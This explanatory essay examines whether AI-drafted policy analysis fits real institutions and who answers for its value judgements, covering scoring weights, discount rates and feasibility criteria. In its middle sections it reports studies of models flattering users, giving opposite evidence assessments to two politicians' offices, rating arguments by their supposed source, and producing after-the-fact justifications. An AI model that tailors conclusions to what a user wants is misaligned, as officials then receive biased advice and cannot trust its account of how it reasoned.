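# AI-drafted policy analysis: whether it fits real institutions and who answers for its judgements

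## What policy analysis is and how language models came to draft it

Policy analysis is advice about a public problem. An analyst defines the problem, compares some options against stated criteria and usually recommends one. The result may be a two-page briefing note for a minister, a consultant's report, a slide deck, or the statement of reasons that accompanies a new regulation. Civil servants, consultancies, think tanks and campaign groups all write policy analysis. Since about 2023, many of them have written it with language models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text that produce text in response to instructions. Sometimes the model only summarises a long document. Sometimes it writes the whole first version, and the document is then machine-drafted, however heavily someone edits it afterwards.

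However well such a draft is written, it matters whether the organisation that receives the advice could carry it out, and which person answers for the draft's judgements about what is important and how important it is. Both questions arise from the work of policy analysis itself, and people asked them long before language models existed.

### The steps of an analysis

Eugene Bardach's *A Practical Guide for Policy Analysis* (2012) divides policy analysis into eight steps. Bardach warns that analysts often take the steps out of order and repeat them.

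The analyst begins by defining the problem, preferably as too much or too little of something, with a number attached. It is easy to build a solution into the definition by mistake. "There is too little shelter for homeless families" implies that the answer is to build shelters, and steers the analyst away from ways to stop families losing their homes. Bardach prefers "too many families are homeless". The analyst then gathers evidence. Bardach counts a fact as evidence, rather than just data, when it could change what someone important believes about the problem.

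Then the analyst lists options. For homeless families, these might include more shelters, rent subsidies and legal help against eviction, all compared with a base case such as carrying on as now. The analyst next chooses criteria, such as cost, the number of families housed, fairness and the chance of passing the legislature, and projects how each option would do on each one. Bardach calls projecting outcomes the hardest step, mostly because nobody can observe the future.

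Usually no option is best on everything, so the analyst has to set out the trade-offs. In one of the book's examples, a police chief can spend $1 million a year on night-shift overtime, which should prevent 200 burglaries, or $250,000 a year on replacing cars faster, which should prevent 50. The overtime costs $750,000 more and prevents 150 more burglaries, so each extra burglary prevented costs $5,000. Whether $5,000 is a good price depends on how much the chief, or the city, cares about burglaries compared with everything else the money could buy.

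The seventh step is to choose an option, or at least pretend to. Bardach argues that an analyst who cannot choose has probably left a trade-off or a cost estimate too vague. He also suggests asking why, if the favoured option is so good, nobody is already doing it. Often the analyst has overlooked officials or interest groups who will resist, or nobody in a position to push the idea has a reason to. The last step is to explain the analysis to its audience, simply enough that an intelligent relative with no interest in politics could follow it.

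### Who advises and who decides

The policy analyst works for a client, often a superior in the same organisation, and may have no power to adopt a policy. The decision-maker is the official or body with that power. In Britain this division goes back to the Northcote-Trevelyan report of 1854, the founding document of the civil service, which gave permanent officials the task of advising and, to some extent, influencing ministers.

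Analysts and decision-makers have different duties. In Bardach's account, analysts take moral and intellectual responsibility for the quality of their work. They may keep their own preference out of the final paper, lay out the trade-offs and leave the choice to the reader. The decision-maker answers for the choice. *Policy making in the era of artificial intelligence*, an early 2025 paper from the Institute for Government, a London think tank, describes senior officials and ministers pressing analysts on how they reached a conclusion, partly to check the quality of the work and partly to bring the trade-offs into the open.

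That questioning rests on the assumption that the analyst made the choices in the paper and can explain them. The assumption is weaker when a machine drafted the paper. If a minister asks why the paper ranks option B above option C, an honest official may have to reply that the draft came that way and the ranking looked reasonable.

### How a language model produces a draft

A language model drafts by computing how likely each possible next fragment of text is, given an official's instruction and any documents the official attaches. The software picks one of the likely fragments, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the draft is complete. The probabilities come from training, in which developers adjust the model until it predicts an enormous body of human writing well, then adjust it further so that it follows instructions. Attached documents change which fragments are likely.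 If the official attaches the department's budget table, the model is more likely to give the correct figure; without the table, it may still produce a figure, which will look just as official. Because the software picks among likely fragments partly by chance, the same question can produce different answers. Ascher (2026), in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, advises US agencies to ask more than once, since disagreement between the answers reveals uncertainty that a single answer would hide.

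Language models are useful for policy work partly because they write fluently and recall a wide range of material. Ascher's rule of thumb is that if humans have written about a subject, a model can too. This helps an official who has only a few days to find out how other countries handle eviction. But a true sentence and a merely plausible one read alike. Medaglia (2025), in *Better Policymaking in the Age of AI*, cites a system that the European Parliament set up to answer citizens' questions about its archives. The system misidentified the first President of the European Commission.

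Models also tend to accept the premises of a request. An official who asks for five ways to build shelters faster will probably get five, and the request's faulty definition of the homelessness problem goes into the draft unexamined.

Better models may well make fewer factual mistakes, but on their own they will not supply unrecorded knowledge about a particular institution. The Institute for Government uses the example of a policy to make hospitals more efficient. A model can summarise published research on running hospitals, but the policy also depends on which parts of the system people are currently gaming, and on how doctors, nurses and administrators will react to a change. A model can often guess that staff will object, because staff often do and people write about it. But if one hospital's finance director has already promised the money to somebody else, and has mentioned this only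 to two colleagues in a corridor, training on published text will not put that in the draft. Somebody has to know it and type it in. Models have improved a great deal since early 2025, and some can now search an organisation's files without step-by-step direction, but this helps only with constraints that someone recorded.

### What governments use it for

Bardach observes that analysts spend far more time hunting for material than thinking about it. He rates time pressure as almost as dangerous to good analysis as political bias, and perhaps more dangerous. Software that condenses a long report in a minute appeals to analysts because it relieves that pressure.

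Some early examples were legislative. In 2023 California's legislature became the first in the United States to use AI to draft a resolution, and Costa Rica soon followed by using ChatGPT to draft a law on AI, according to the OECD's *Governing with Artificial Intelligence*. Using AI to draft a law about AI looks partly like a publicity stunt, and the duller everyday uses probably matter more.

In Britain, the government's Incubator for Artificial Intelligence built Redbox, which officials used for tasks such as summarising submissions (papers in which civil servants make recommendations to ministers). By early 2025 it had more than 1,000 users across the Cabinet Office and the science department. The Incubator retired Redbox in December 2025, but the trade department had by then developed its own version into a different tool. Dennen and Chernbumroong (2026), in *From Redbox to DBT Assist*,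 describe this successor, which can check a submission's argument and evidence before it goes to the minister. The two developers remind their colleagues that when an official puts an AI summary into a submission, "their name is on it".

Other tools serve single steps of the analysis:

- **Reading the evidence.** British officials sort consultation responses into themes with a tool called Consult.
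- **Finding options.** Singapore's government gives its officials Ideathon, which generates ideas and has a setting for how creative they should be.
- **Projecting costs.** Germany's statistical office is developing a system to find the passages in a draft law that change compliance costs. The plan is for software to estimate the low costs, while staff work out the high ones by hand.
- **Gauging consent.** Parlex, another British tool, forecasts from past debates how members of parliament might react to a proposal. It can draw only on what they have said on the record.
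- **Explaining the result.** New Zealand's Parliamentary Counsel Office, which drafts the country's laws, tested AI first drafts of the clause-by-clause notes that accompany a bill, as Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?*, reports.

The boldest plans are in the United States, where a federal agency that wants a new regulation generally publishes a proposal with its reasons, takes public comments and has to respond to the significant ones, which takes a lot of writing. Ascher lists a 2025 proposal by DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, to use a language model to rescind half of all federal regulations; a Treasury tool that identifies rules for repeal and drafts regulatory documents; and the Department of Transportation's reported plan to write proposed rules with Google's Gemini. These are a proposal, an agency's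 description of its own tool and a press report, and we can't tell from them how many rules in force began as a model's output.

Reports from the second half of 2026 give a better, though still rough, sense of scale. *AI should be catalyst to rethink how Government operates, Ministers told* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that a paper for an Irish Cabinet subcommittee described AI use across the public service as uneven and mainly for drafting, summarising and processing documents. *Government departments deny using AI to answer questions from TDs* (Hosford, 2026) reports that Irish civil servants may use certain tools but may not generate answers with them (TDs are members of the lower house of parliament).

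In Britain's Civil Service People Survey for 2025, which drew 343,961 responses, 27 per cent of respondents said that AI saved them an hour or more a week, as did 57 per cent at the science department, according to *Whitehall AI Survey Reveals Civil Servant Usage Amid Speechwriter Controversy*, a summary by the news aggregator Head Topics. These figures are respondents' own estimates, and saving time does not necessarily mean doing more or better work. When the trade department tried Microsoft's Copilot assistant with 1,000 staff, they saved the most time on written tasks, but the evaluators found no evidence of higher productivity, according to Civil Service World's *Copilot* (2025).

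It is harder to establish how much AI-written text reaches the public. In December 2026 the Telegraph ran 260 recent British government publications through Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI produced a text. Pangram classed seven per cent of them, about 18 documents, as wholly or partly AI-written, and gave one Ministry of Defence report a score of 85 per cent. These figures come from a summary of the findings in the Russian newspaper Argumenty i Fakty. Detectors can miss AI text and flag human text, so the true share could be higher or lower than seven per cent. The figure is also consistent with the much higher share of officials who use AI every week, since they may use it to summarise background papers without any of its text appearing in the published document.

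### Two separate ways to fail

Applicability is whether a named institution could carry out a recommendation with the powers, money, staff, consent and time it has. Accountability is the duty of an identifiable person to explain a decision to others who can question it and impose consequences. An analysis can easily have one without the other, which is a reason not to treat both as parts of a single "quality".

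Suppose a language model drafts a paper recommending that a defence ministry inspect its small depots every three years instead of every year, and spend the savings on the large ones. The ministry has the legal power, inspectors and budget to do this immediately. Then a fault at a small depot injures someone, and a parliamentary committee asks who decided that small depots could bear more risk. The official who sent the paper had checked its figures, which were correct, and the minister had approved it as an efficiency measure. The priority given to large depots was already in the model's first draft, and nobody remembers choosing it.

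The case is invented, but the conditions for it exist. In *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents*, Thomas (2026) reports from a freedom of information request that the ministry does not centrally track this use and leaves individual staff to verify what the tools produce. A named official may still be responsible for every one of the ministry's papers. Draft guidance for British government staff, which Tom's Hardware described in September 2026 in *UK government tells staff to stop thanking AI chatbots*, makes them responsible for any content or decision that involves AI input. Under that guidance, the committee would know which official to call, but the official would still have no reason to give for a ranking they never noticed.

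The opposite failure can happen without AI. Bardach discusses a student project that compared ways of cutting carbon emissions. The students judged the most effective options, which involved a carbon tax, to be politically unviable, and recommended doing as many of the feasible things as possible. Suppose instead that an analyst had ranked the tax first, signed the paper and persuaded a minister to sign it too. Both could defend every judgement in it, including how much weight they gave to future generations and to this year's fuel bills, but the legislature would still vote it down.

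## Where value judgements enter a drafted analysis

Every step of a policy analysis involves at least one normative judgement, which is a judgement about what matters, how much it matters or what ought to be done, and which facts alone do not settle. Some are hard to miss. If a paper recommends cutting pensions to pay for schools, the reader knows that somebody has taken a side. Others sit inside sentences that look like plain description, and language models write such sentences very smoothly. In a machine-drafted paper on homelessness, they might read like this:

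| Step | What somebody has to decide | A line from the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Defining the problem | Whose problem it is | "Rough sleeping is deterring shoppers from the city centre." |
| Listing options | Which options to leave out | "The city has three options." |
| Choosing criteria | What counts as doing well | "We compared the options on cost and numbers helped." |
| Weighing the criteria | How much each one matters | "On balance, rent subsidies perform best." |
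| Valuing future benefits | How much less a later benefit counts | "The scheme does not pay for itself." |
| Judging the evidence | How sure is sure enough | "Evidence shows that rent subsidies prevent homelessness." |

The draft's first line defines the problem as one for shopkeepers. Moving the people sleeping on the high street to an underpass half a mile away would count as success by that definition, but would achieve nothing if the problem is that several hundred people have nowhere safe to sleep. Both descriptions may be true, so checking the facts won't reveal that the draft has chosen between them.

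Missing options are harder to notice. Here, the city could also build public housing or cap rents. An analyst who left those out might have judged them too slow or too political, and could say so. A model may have left them out only because lists of options in its training text tend to be short. Criteria can go missing in the same way. A comparison based only on cost and the number of people helped leaves out what homeless people themselves want, which in effect gives their wishes a weight of zero.

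Developers have written rules for how their models should handle contested political questions, but none of these lines looks like a contested political question.

### A memo about homelessness

Suppose the city asks a model to compare three uses of its homelessness budget. Rent subsidies would go to households about to lose their homes. Shelters would offer more emergency beds. Supportive housing would give permanent flats, with staff on hand, to people who have been on the street for years and are often ill or addicted. The memo scores each option out of 10 on three criteria, with 10 the best, and combines the scores in the usual way:

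S = sum of (weight × score)

The weights are fractions that add up to 1. With weights of 0.5 for people helped, 0.2 for benefit to the worst off and 0.3 for low cost, the rent subsidy gets (0.5 × 8) + (0.2 × 3) + (0.3 × 6) = 6.4.

| Option | People helped | Benefit to the worst off | Low cost | S with weights 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 | S with weights 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | S with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
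| Rent subsidy | 8 | 3 | 6 | **6.4** | 4.6 | 5.7 |
| Shelters | 6 | 5 | 7 | 6.1 | 5.6 | **6.0** |
| Supportive housing | 3 | 9 | 4 | 4.5 | **6.8** | 5.3 |

The first set of weights favours rent subsidies. The second puts most of the weight on the worst off, which moves supportive housing from last place to first, even though the same people are homeless and each option would have the same effects. Equal weights make shelters the winner. They are also a value judgement, because they treat a point of cost as mattering exactly as much as a point of benefit to the worst off.

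The weights set how much a gain on one criterion makes up for a loss on another. In the first set, gaining one point for people helped makes up for losing two and a half points for the worst off (0.5 ÷ 0.2). In the second set, gaining one point for the worst off makes up for losing three points for people helped. Few officials have an opinion on whether a weight should be 0.2 or 0.6, but many have one on whether the city should pass over a person who has slept rough for ten years in order to keep several families in their flats.

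Adding up the scores is also a choice, because it lets a good score on cost make up for a terrible score on anything else. Someone who thinks the city must never abandon its worst-off residents would want a minimum score for them instead of a weight. If the memo dropped every option that scored below 4 for the worst off, rent subsidies would be eliminated, and shelters would rank first under the first set of weights. There are also hidden choices in the scores themselves. For example, "people helped" might count a person who gets a bed for one night the same as a person who gets a home.

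Readers can dispute the weights in a memo if they are stated. Many drafts rank the options "on balance" without stating any weights, and the model may not have applied any. A reader then can't check how much the worst off counted. If an official asks afterwards, the model can produce a set of weights that fits the ranking, but these are not much use as a record of how it was made.

One remedy is to let people choose the options and criteria and have the model supply only the scores. Bina, Luong and colleagues (2025) tried this with local climate policies in *On Large Language Models as Data Sources for Policy Deliberation*. They chose the policies and eleven criteria, nine of them about quality of life, and asked GPT-4, now a very old model, for the scores. They then ranked the policies with a standard formula, and the result roughly agreed with a ranking based on their own lab members' averaged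 scores. This is encouraging for a first draft, though agreement with one university lab doesn't make the scores right. One of the nine quality-of-life criteria was "moral considerations", so the model was still scoring policies on ethics. Bina and colleagues suggest that policymakers perhaps shouldn't judge effects on well-being without consulting the public.

### Discounting the future

Supportive housing costs a lot at the start and may save money on hospitals and policing for decades. To compare the two, analysts discount future benefits, which means counting them for less the further off they are. A benefit B that arrives in t years is worth B ÷ (1 + r)^t today, where r is the discount rate. A benefit of $100 million in 30 years is worth about $55 million today at a rate of 2 per cent, but only about $13 million at 7 per cent. If a project costs $30 million now and delivers that benefit,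 it is worth the money at 2 per cent but not at 7 per cent, and it breaks even at about 4.1 per cent.

Economists often calculate the discount rate as r = δ + ηg, where g is a forecast of how fast people will get richer. The other two terms are largely ethical. δ is how much less a benefit counts just because it comes later, and η is how quickly an extra dollar loses importance as the person who gets it becomes richer. Suppose two analysts agree that g is 2 per cent. If one sets δ at zero and η at 1, the rate is 2 per cent. If the other sets δ at 3 per cent and η at 2, it is 7 per cent, because they disagree about what people today owe future generations.

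Many finance ministries prescribe a discount rate, so someone has made that judgement and can answer for it. A model without the ministry's guidance may use another rate common in published work, or may write that a scheme "does not pay for itself" without mentioning a rate.

### Whether analysts can leave the values to officials

Analysts can give the old answer that values are the official's business and that their own job is only to report the evidence. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1950s about whether anyone can divide the work that way.

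Richard Rudner's *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) argues that scientists make a value judgement whenever they accept a hypothesis. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so the scientist has to decide whether it is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison takes better evidence than accepting that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. A defender of value-free science can reply that choosing a research topic involves values only before the science starts, but accepting a hypothesis is part of the science. Rudner also wonders how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had to be that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they ever framed the question that way.

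Jeffrey (1956) responds in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* that if accepting a hypothesis requires value judgements, scientists should stop accepting hypotheses. They should instead report how probable each one is and let other people act on that. His example is a batch of polio vaccine that may contain live virus. A doctor wants to give it to children, and a vet wants to give it to pet monkeys. The batch might be safe enough for the monkeys but not for the children, so a scientist who declared it "safe" or "unsafe" would give either the doctor or the vet the wrong answer. Both could use an estimate of the probability that the batch is free of live virus.

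Suppose that acting on a claim brings a gain if the claim is true and a loss if it is false. If p is the probability that the claim is true, acting is worthwhile when p × gain is greater than (1 − p) × loss, or when p is greater than loss ÷ (gain + loss). Suppose also that a draft says "supportive housing reduces hospital admissions", and a fair reading of the studies makes this 80 per cent likely. The housing department is considering a pilot of twenty flats, where the loss would be about the same size as the gain. It needs p to be above 50 per cent, so it should go ahead. The hospital is considering closing a ward because it expects fewer patients, and there the loss would be nine times the gain. It needs p to be above 90 per cent, so it should keep the ward open. Because the draft gives no probability, it would mislead the hospital, although an official checking the sentence against the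 studies would probably let it pass.

Rudner anticipated this reply. He argues that a scientist who reports a probability of 80 per cent has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 80 per cent, and that accepting a hypothesis takes a value judgement. Jeffrey answers that scientists should not accept that sort of hypothesis either. This sounds evasive, but Jeffrey openly admits that his view faces difficulties that may be fatal. It needs a satisfactory theory of probability, it would be hard to put into practice, and it does not resemble real science, whose textbooks list Maxwell's equations as laws without attaching a probability to them.

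Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, gives a more practical reason for doubting that probabilities keep values out of an analysis. Researchers risk error well before they reach a conclusion, when they choose a method, classify their data and interpret the results. Her examples come from research on whether dioxins, a family of toxic chemicals, cause cancer. Pathologists looking at slides of rat livers had to decide whether borderline growths counted as tumours. Counting too many makes the chemical look more dangerous than it is and may burden industry needlessly, while counting too few may leave people exposed. Any final probability depends on how the pathologists classified the doubtful slides. Douglas concludes that researchers need to weigh the consequences of error wherever an error could do harm.

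The homelessness studies also contain debatable value judgements. Someone had to decide whether a family sleeping on a relative's sofa is homeless, and whether to count people who dropped out of the study as failures, and each choice affects the 80 per cent figure.

Some philosophers still defend a value-neutral ideal for risk assessment, in which assessors aim only to describe reality accurately and values are handled in a separate, structured stage. Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019), in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, concede that this defence defeats some versions of the argument about error. They reply that research still involves trade-offs that no formal method or general rule can resolve, so it is better to admit that values are involved.

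If a draft states conclusions without probabilities, Rudner's argument implies that each "evidence shows" contains a decision about how much error is tolerable. If a model wrote the sentence, perhaps no official made that decision. Rudner's worst case was scientists who make such judgements "intuitively, unconsciously, haphazardly", and a machine-drafted sentence that nobody questioned is at least as bad. Jeffrey's view implies that the draft should simply replace the conclusion with a probability and let each reader weigh the consequences of error. A model will usually supply a probability on request, but somebody still has to check whether its 80 per cent predictions come true about 80 per cent of the time. On Douglas's view, the draft should also note the doubtful classifications behind the probability.

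Jeffrey seems right about the last step, and Douglas about the earlier ones. Giving a probability, with a few lines on the doubtful cases, is much better than writing "evidence shows", because it leaves most of the judgement to the person who has to live with any mistake.

### What a model emphasises by default

A model's draft will emphasise some things over others even if nobody specifies what it should prioritise. Finding out which things requires some kind of measure, and *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) offers one for proposals about AI.

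The instrument scores a proposal on five attributes: national security, safety, competition, civil and human rights, and economic resilience. Each attribute has a rubric, a list of weighted items. The scorer marks each item from 0 (the proposal doesn't address it) through 25 (a symbolic mention) up to 100 (a central, enforceable requirement), then multiplies the marks by the weights and adds them up, as in the homelessness memo. Under safety, testing requirements have a weight of 25 per cent and whistleblower protection has 10 per cent. A bill with full marks only for testing would therefore score 25 for safety, while one with full marks only for whistleblower protection would score 10. Someone who thinks whistleblowers give the best early warning of a disaster will think these weights should be reversed, but they can see the weights, change them and run the scores again.

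Carvão and colleagues state that the instrument measures emphasis. A high score for safety means that the proposal contains strong safety provisions, not that they would work or that the proposal is good. An official could still use it to discover that a draft presented as balanced is mostly about national security. Someone would have to write new rubrics to use it for housing or health.

The instrument also shows differences between models. In *When Federal Agencies Pick AI Vendors, They Are Buying Different Policy Interpretations* (2026), the same group gave several commercial models identical rubrics and prompts, first for 91 reference policies and then for 883 more documents. One document was a Biden administration rule on which countries could buy the most powerful American AI systems. ChatGPT and Claude identified its provisions on cybersecurity, compliance and audits as well as its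 export controls. Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, treated it almost entirely as an export control document. In nearly two-thirds of cases, Grok reduced a bill to one dominant attribute, and in over a third it gave that attribute more than 80 per cent of the total weight. ChatGPT and Claude were more than twice as likely to recognise several goals at once. The Chinese models DeepSeek and Kimi behaved more like Grok.

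The authors don't claim that any model has a permanent worldview. They can't tell whether training, product design or hidden instructions cause the differences, which an update could change. They measured attention, not position on a left-right scale. But attention matters a good deal in a first draft, because if an agency's model puts nearly all its weight on one aspect of a policy, the official may never learn that there was a trade-off to make.

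Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, asked four models how far they agreed with statements that were either given no author or attributed to "a person from China". All four agreed less when statements carried that attribution. Agreement fell most in DeepSeek Reasoner, itself a Chinese model, by 6.18 per cent overall and by 24.43 per cent for statements on politics and international relations.

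A chat model can rate the same argument differently depending on who is said to have made it. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (Loi, 2026) summarises a test, which Loi registered in advance, in which five chat models and one specialised evaluator gave 2,976 ratings of the strength of six fixed arguments. Only the supposed source changed. GPT-6 Sol gave a national security argument about AI an average of 0.64 out of 1 when it was attributed to the College Republicans, and 0.36 when it was attributed to CODEPINK, an anti-war group. A general dislike of CODEPINK would have lowered its ratings for a civil rights argument too, but the two sources got almost the same rating for that one, 0.72 and 0.74. The likelier explanation, which Loi offers without claiming to have isolated it, is that the model marks an argument down when it doesn't sound like something the source would say. For GPT-4o and the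 specialised evaluator, the differences between sources were small in every comparison.

Loi thinks the source of an argument is sometimes relevant. When a conservative institute argues for a carbon tax, the surprise is some evidence, because the institute probably suffered for saying it. He objects that models apply no stated rule. In his earlier exploratory runs, Claude Sonnet 4 ended one conversation by writing that an argument's strength should not depend on who makes it. After another, in which its ratings had moved by 0.40 as the source changed, it wrote that it is important to consider the source.

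Sources matter in policy work because most of the material names the organisation that sent it. If a landlords' association supports rent subsidies and a tenants' union opposes them, a model summarising the responses may discount both as out of character, even though they might be the two most informative. The number of responses may have a similar effect, since in one test a model followed the number of public comments.

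### Prompts that contain the answer

The official's own request can also decide the outcome. AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government’s Decisions?* reports a small test by this European campaign group, using prompts that officials might write. In one case, a model had to reply to two emails about AI regulation. One, from the office of Saskia Esken, a centre-left German politician, raised the concern that without strong rules a few big companies would entrench their power. The other, from the office of Friedrich Merz, the centre-right chancellor, raised concerns about the burden of sweeping rules. Both asked what the evidence most strongly supported and for an honest account of the uncertainties. The model's reply to Esken's office was that the evidence favoured strong regulation, while its reply to Merz's office was that the evidence favoured caution about regulation, both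 with medium confidence.

AlgorithmWatch attributes this to the change of politician, but the emails also stated what each office already believed, so the test can't separate the effect of the name from the effect of the stated belief. This hardly matters in practice, because real requests usually include both. The group also reports exceptions, in which the answer stayed the same or included a note that the request presumed a conclusion. Loi is one of the test's two authors, so it isn't fully independent of his own studies.

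Sycophancy, the tendency to fit an answer to what the user seems to want, can build up over a conversation. Ascher's *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* describes how later answers can treat a premise the user mentioned early on as established and build on it without examining it. Officials and ministers hold long conversations with models. Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister, told Die Zeit that he often spends an hour or two a day structuring his thoughts with a chatbot. He said he speaks an idea, asks for two or three more, thinks, and repeats the process, usually four or five times. When AlgorithmWatch asked his ministry for the prompts, the ministry replied that he had not used chatbots in his role as minister. Any judgements settled in those conversations would not appear in the prompt later used to produce a draft.

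Many newer models work through a problem in writing before they answer. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) compares the reasoning that models write with and without a biasing cue in the prompt, and concludes that reasoning reduces sycophancy but also masks it. Presumably the model follows the cue less often, but when it does, the official gets a respectable argument for the conclusion they hinted at. Ascher recommends that officials avoid prompts with a built-in conclusion, ask for the main objections before the answer, and show the prompt to whoever reviews the draft. The last suggestion is the most useful, because people who write leading questions rarely notice.

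### Human analysts have values too

Human analysts also leave out options, choose weights without disclosing them and tell ministers what they want to hear. Ascher concedes that none of these risks is entirely new, since every senior official depends on fallible subordinates. On some measures, people do worse than models. *Label Over Logic? How Source Cues Bias Human Fallacy Judgments More Than LLMs* (2026) reports that the name of a source sways people more than it sways models when they judge whether an argument is fallacious. For any single memo, then, the model may well be the less biased author.

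An omission is harder to detect when many offices use the same model. Suppose ten cities each have an analyst write a homelessness memo, and each analyst independently has a 30 per cent chance of omitting the worst off from the criteria. On average, three memos will have the gap, and the chance that all ten have it is about 1 in 170,000. If all ten cities instead use one model, and there is a 30 per cent chance that it omits the worst off by default, the average is still three memos, but the chance that all ten have the gap is 30 per cent. In that case, the cities can't discover the omission by reading each other's memos, and the ten matching memos look like a consensus.

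Real offices fall somewhere between these two cases. Analysts who went to the same universities and follow the same manual also share blind spots, and one model gives different answers to different prompts. Buying models from several companies might help, but different companies' models sometimes give the same answer. After the United States announced new tariffs in April 2025, observers worked out the formula behind them and found that several chatbots gave the same formula when asked how to fix a trade deficit, though they warned that it was crude. Nobody has shown that officials got the formula from a chatbot, and AlgorithmWatch, which reports the episode, calls the link unprovable.

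One advantage of models is that their value judgements are much easier to test than a human analyst's. A city could run its homelessness memo a hundred times, swap the landlords' association with the tenants' union, remove the mayor's name, and count how often the recommendation changes. No human analyst would agree to do this, and they would remember their earlier memos while writing the later ones.

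## Criteria for whether a recommendation fits its institution

If the city in the homelessness memo cares most about its worst-off residents, supportive housing scores highest, at 6.8. The scheme needs 40 caseworkers to visit the tenants, get them to medical appointments and calm the neighbours. The city employs 12 and can recruit about 10 a year, so hiring the other 28 would take about 2.8 years. The grant that pays for the scheme runs out after 18 months, when the city would have 27 caseworkers, 13 too few.

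The memo's facts are correct, but none of its three criteria depends on whether the city can hire anybody. An official could therefore check every figure and still send the mayor a recommendation the city can't carry out.

To check whether a recommendation fits its institution, an analyst has to ask about legal authority, money, administrative capacity, the consent of people who can block the plan, time, and fit with existing programmes. Writers on policy analysis have drawn up similar lists for over fifty years, but none covers all six well.

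### What earlier lists include

Arnold Meltsner's *Political Feasibility and Policy Analysis* (1972) is mostly about consent. The analyst works out who might support, oppose or ignore a proposal, what each of them wants and believes, what resources they can use, and where the decision will happen. This would help the city predict a council vote on supportive housing, but it wouldn't reveal the shortage of caseworkers.

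Carl Patton and David Sawicki's textbook on policy analysis uses a wider set of criteria, grouped as technical, economic, political and administrative. California State University, Long Beach's *PPA 670 Policy Analysis*, a set of course notes with much the same headings, divides the administrative criteria into authority, commitment, capacity and support. The notes put legality under politics, presumably because politicians can change the law.

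British officials use five "cases", which the UK government's *Green Book* (2026) describes as perspectives on one proposal. The strategic case explains why the government should act and how the proposal fits with its other work. The economic case compares the options' value to society. The commercial case deals with suppliers, the financial case with whether the public bodies involved can afford the proposal, and the management case with the practical arrangements. Legal power has no case of its own. Officials can treat legal considerations as an objective, as a condition that every option has to meet, or as a cost or benefit. The choice matters because a large enough benefit can outweigh a cost but not a condition.

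*Building State Capability*, a book on reforming governments by Matt Andrews, Lant Pritchett and Michael Woolcock, has the shortest list of criteria. Reformers need authority (political, legal, organisational and personal support), acceptance by the people affected, and ability, which covers time, money and skills. A group rates each as low, mid or large and writes down its assumptions. This is a good way to start a discussion, but a single rating for ability can hide a specific shortage. A city with plenty of money and no caseworkers might rate its ability "mid", and readers wouldn't know from that what to fix.

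| Criterion | PPA 670 notes | Green Book | *Building State Capability* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | Political and administrative | No case of its own | Authority |
| Money | Economic and administrative | Financial case | Ability |
| Administrative capacity | Administrative | Commercial and management cases | Ability |
| Consent | Political and administrative | No case of its own | Acceptance and authority |
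| Time | No heading | Management case | Ability |
| Fit with running programmes | No heading | Strategic case | No heading |

The GRADE Evidence to Decision framework, which panels use to write health guidelines, includes resources, acceptability and feasibility alongside benefits, harms and fairness. A panel writing for thousands of hospitals can't know whether each one has enough nurses, so it can only judge feasibility in general terms. But the framework lets a panel answer "varies" or "don't know" and gives it a place to record its evidence, and both features are worth copying.

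### The six criteria

**Legal authority.** The organisation that would carry out the recommendation must have the legal power to do so. The statute or city charter usually shows whether it does, and a government lawyer can confirm that it covers the case. A rent cap, for example, may be lawful only if the state legislature imposes it. *Building State Capability* describes a ministry of industry, in a country the book calls Mantio, that set out to cut regulation for one struggling sector. Many of the regulations belonged to other ministries and to municipal offices, which had no part in the reform and saw no need for it.

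**Money.** Who pays, from which budget, and for how long? The published budget shows what the city has allocated, and the finance director knows how much of that is already committed. HM Treasury's *Guidance on Developing Business Cases for Projects and Programmes* (2026) distinguishes value for money, which concerns society, from affordability, which concerns the public purse. Supportive housing could easily be good value for money but unaffordable for the city. If it costs the city $2 million a year and saves the hospital $3 million, society is $1 million better off, but the city is still $2 million short unless the hospital agrees to pay.

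**Administrative capacity.** The organisation needs enough people with the right skills, and they need time for the new work. A staffing list shows how many there are, but only the team's manager may know what they are doing now. If the 12 caseworkers already have full caseloads, the city needs 40 new ones, which takes four years. If they are free but two caseworkers leave for every ten the city hires, it takes 3.5 years instead of the original 2.8. Staff also have to be willing to do the work. *The Policy Implementation Process* (1975) quotes a definition by a researcher named Williams that requires an organisation to motivate its people as well as bring them together.

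**Consent.** Who could stop this, and have they agreed? An analyst can look up the formal approvals in the law and the council's rules. For the rest, somebody has to go and ask, often several people, since authority is seldom located in one office or person, as Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock (2016), in *Managing Your Authorizing Environment in a PDIA Process*, point out. (PDIA is the trio's step-by-step method of reform.)

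A typical draft calls an option "politically difficult" without explaining why. Giandomenico Majone's *On the Notion of Political Feasibility* (1975) argues that analysts should always be ready to translate that judgement into specific constraints, such as limited political resources, limits on who may gain or lose, and the rules of the institutions involved. "Politically difficult" might mean that the mayor is two votes short, that one district would have to put up with all the building work, or that the charter requires a referendum, and the mayor would respond differently to each.

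It also helps to separate people who dislike a plan from people who can block it. In an exercise from *Building State Capability*, reformers score each person or organisation from 1 to 10 for likely support and for influence. A neighbour who strongly opposes the plan but has no power over it might score 1 on both.

**Time.** Can every step be finished before the legal deadline passes or the money or political support runs out? The grant letter gives the end date, and whoever last recruited caseworkers knows how long it took. *Analyzing Political Feasibility* (Webber, 1986) counts timeliness among the things that make a policy feasible. Plans often fail this test because each step looks reasonable on its own but together they take too long. If permits take nine months, renovating the flats takes six and moving tenants in takes five, the plan needs 20 months, two more than the grant allows.

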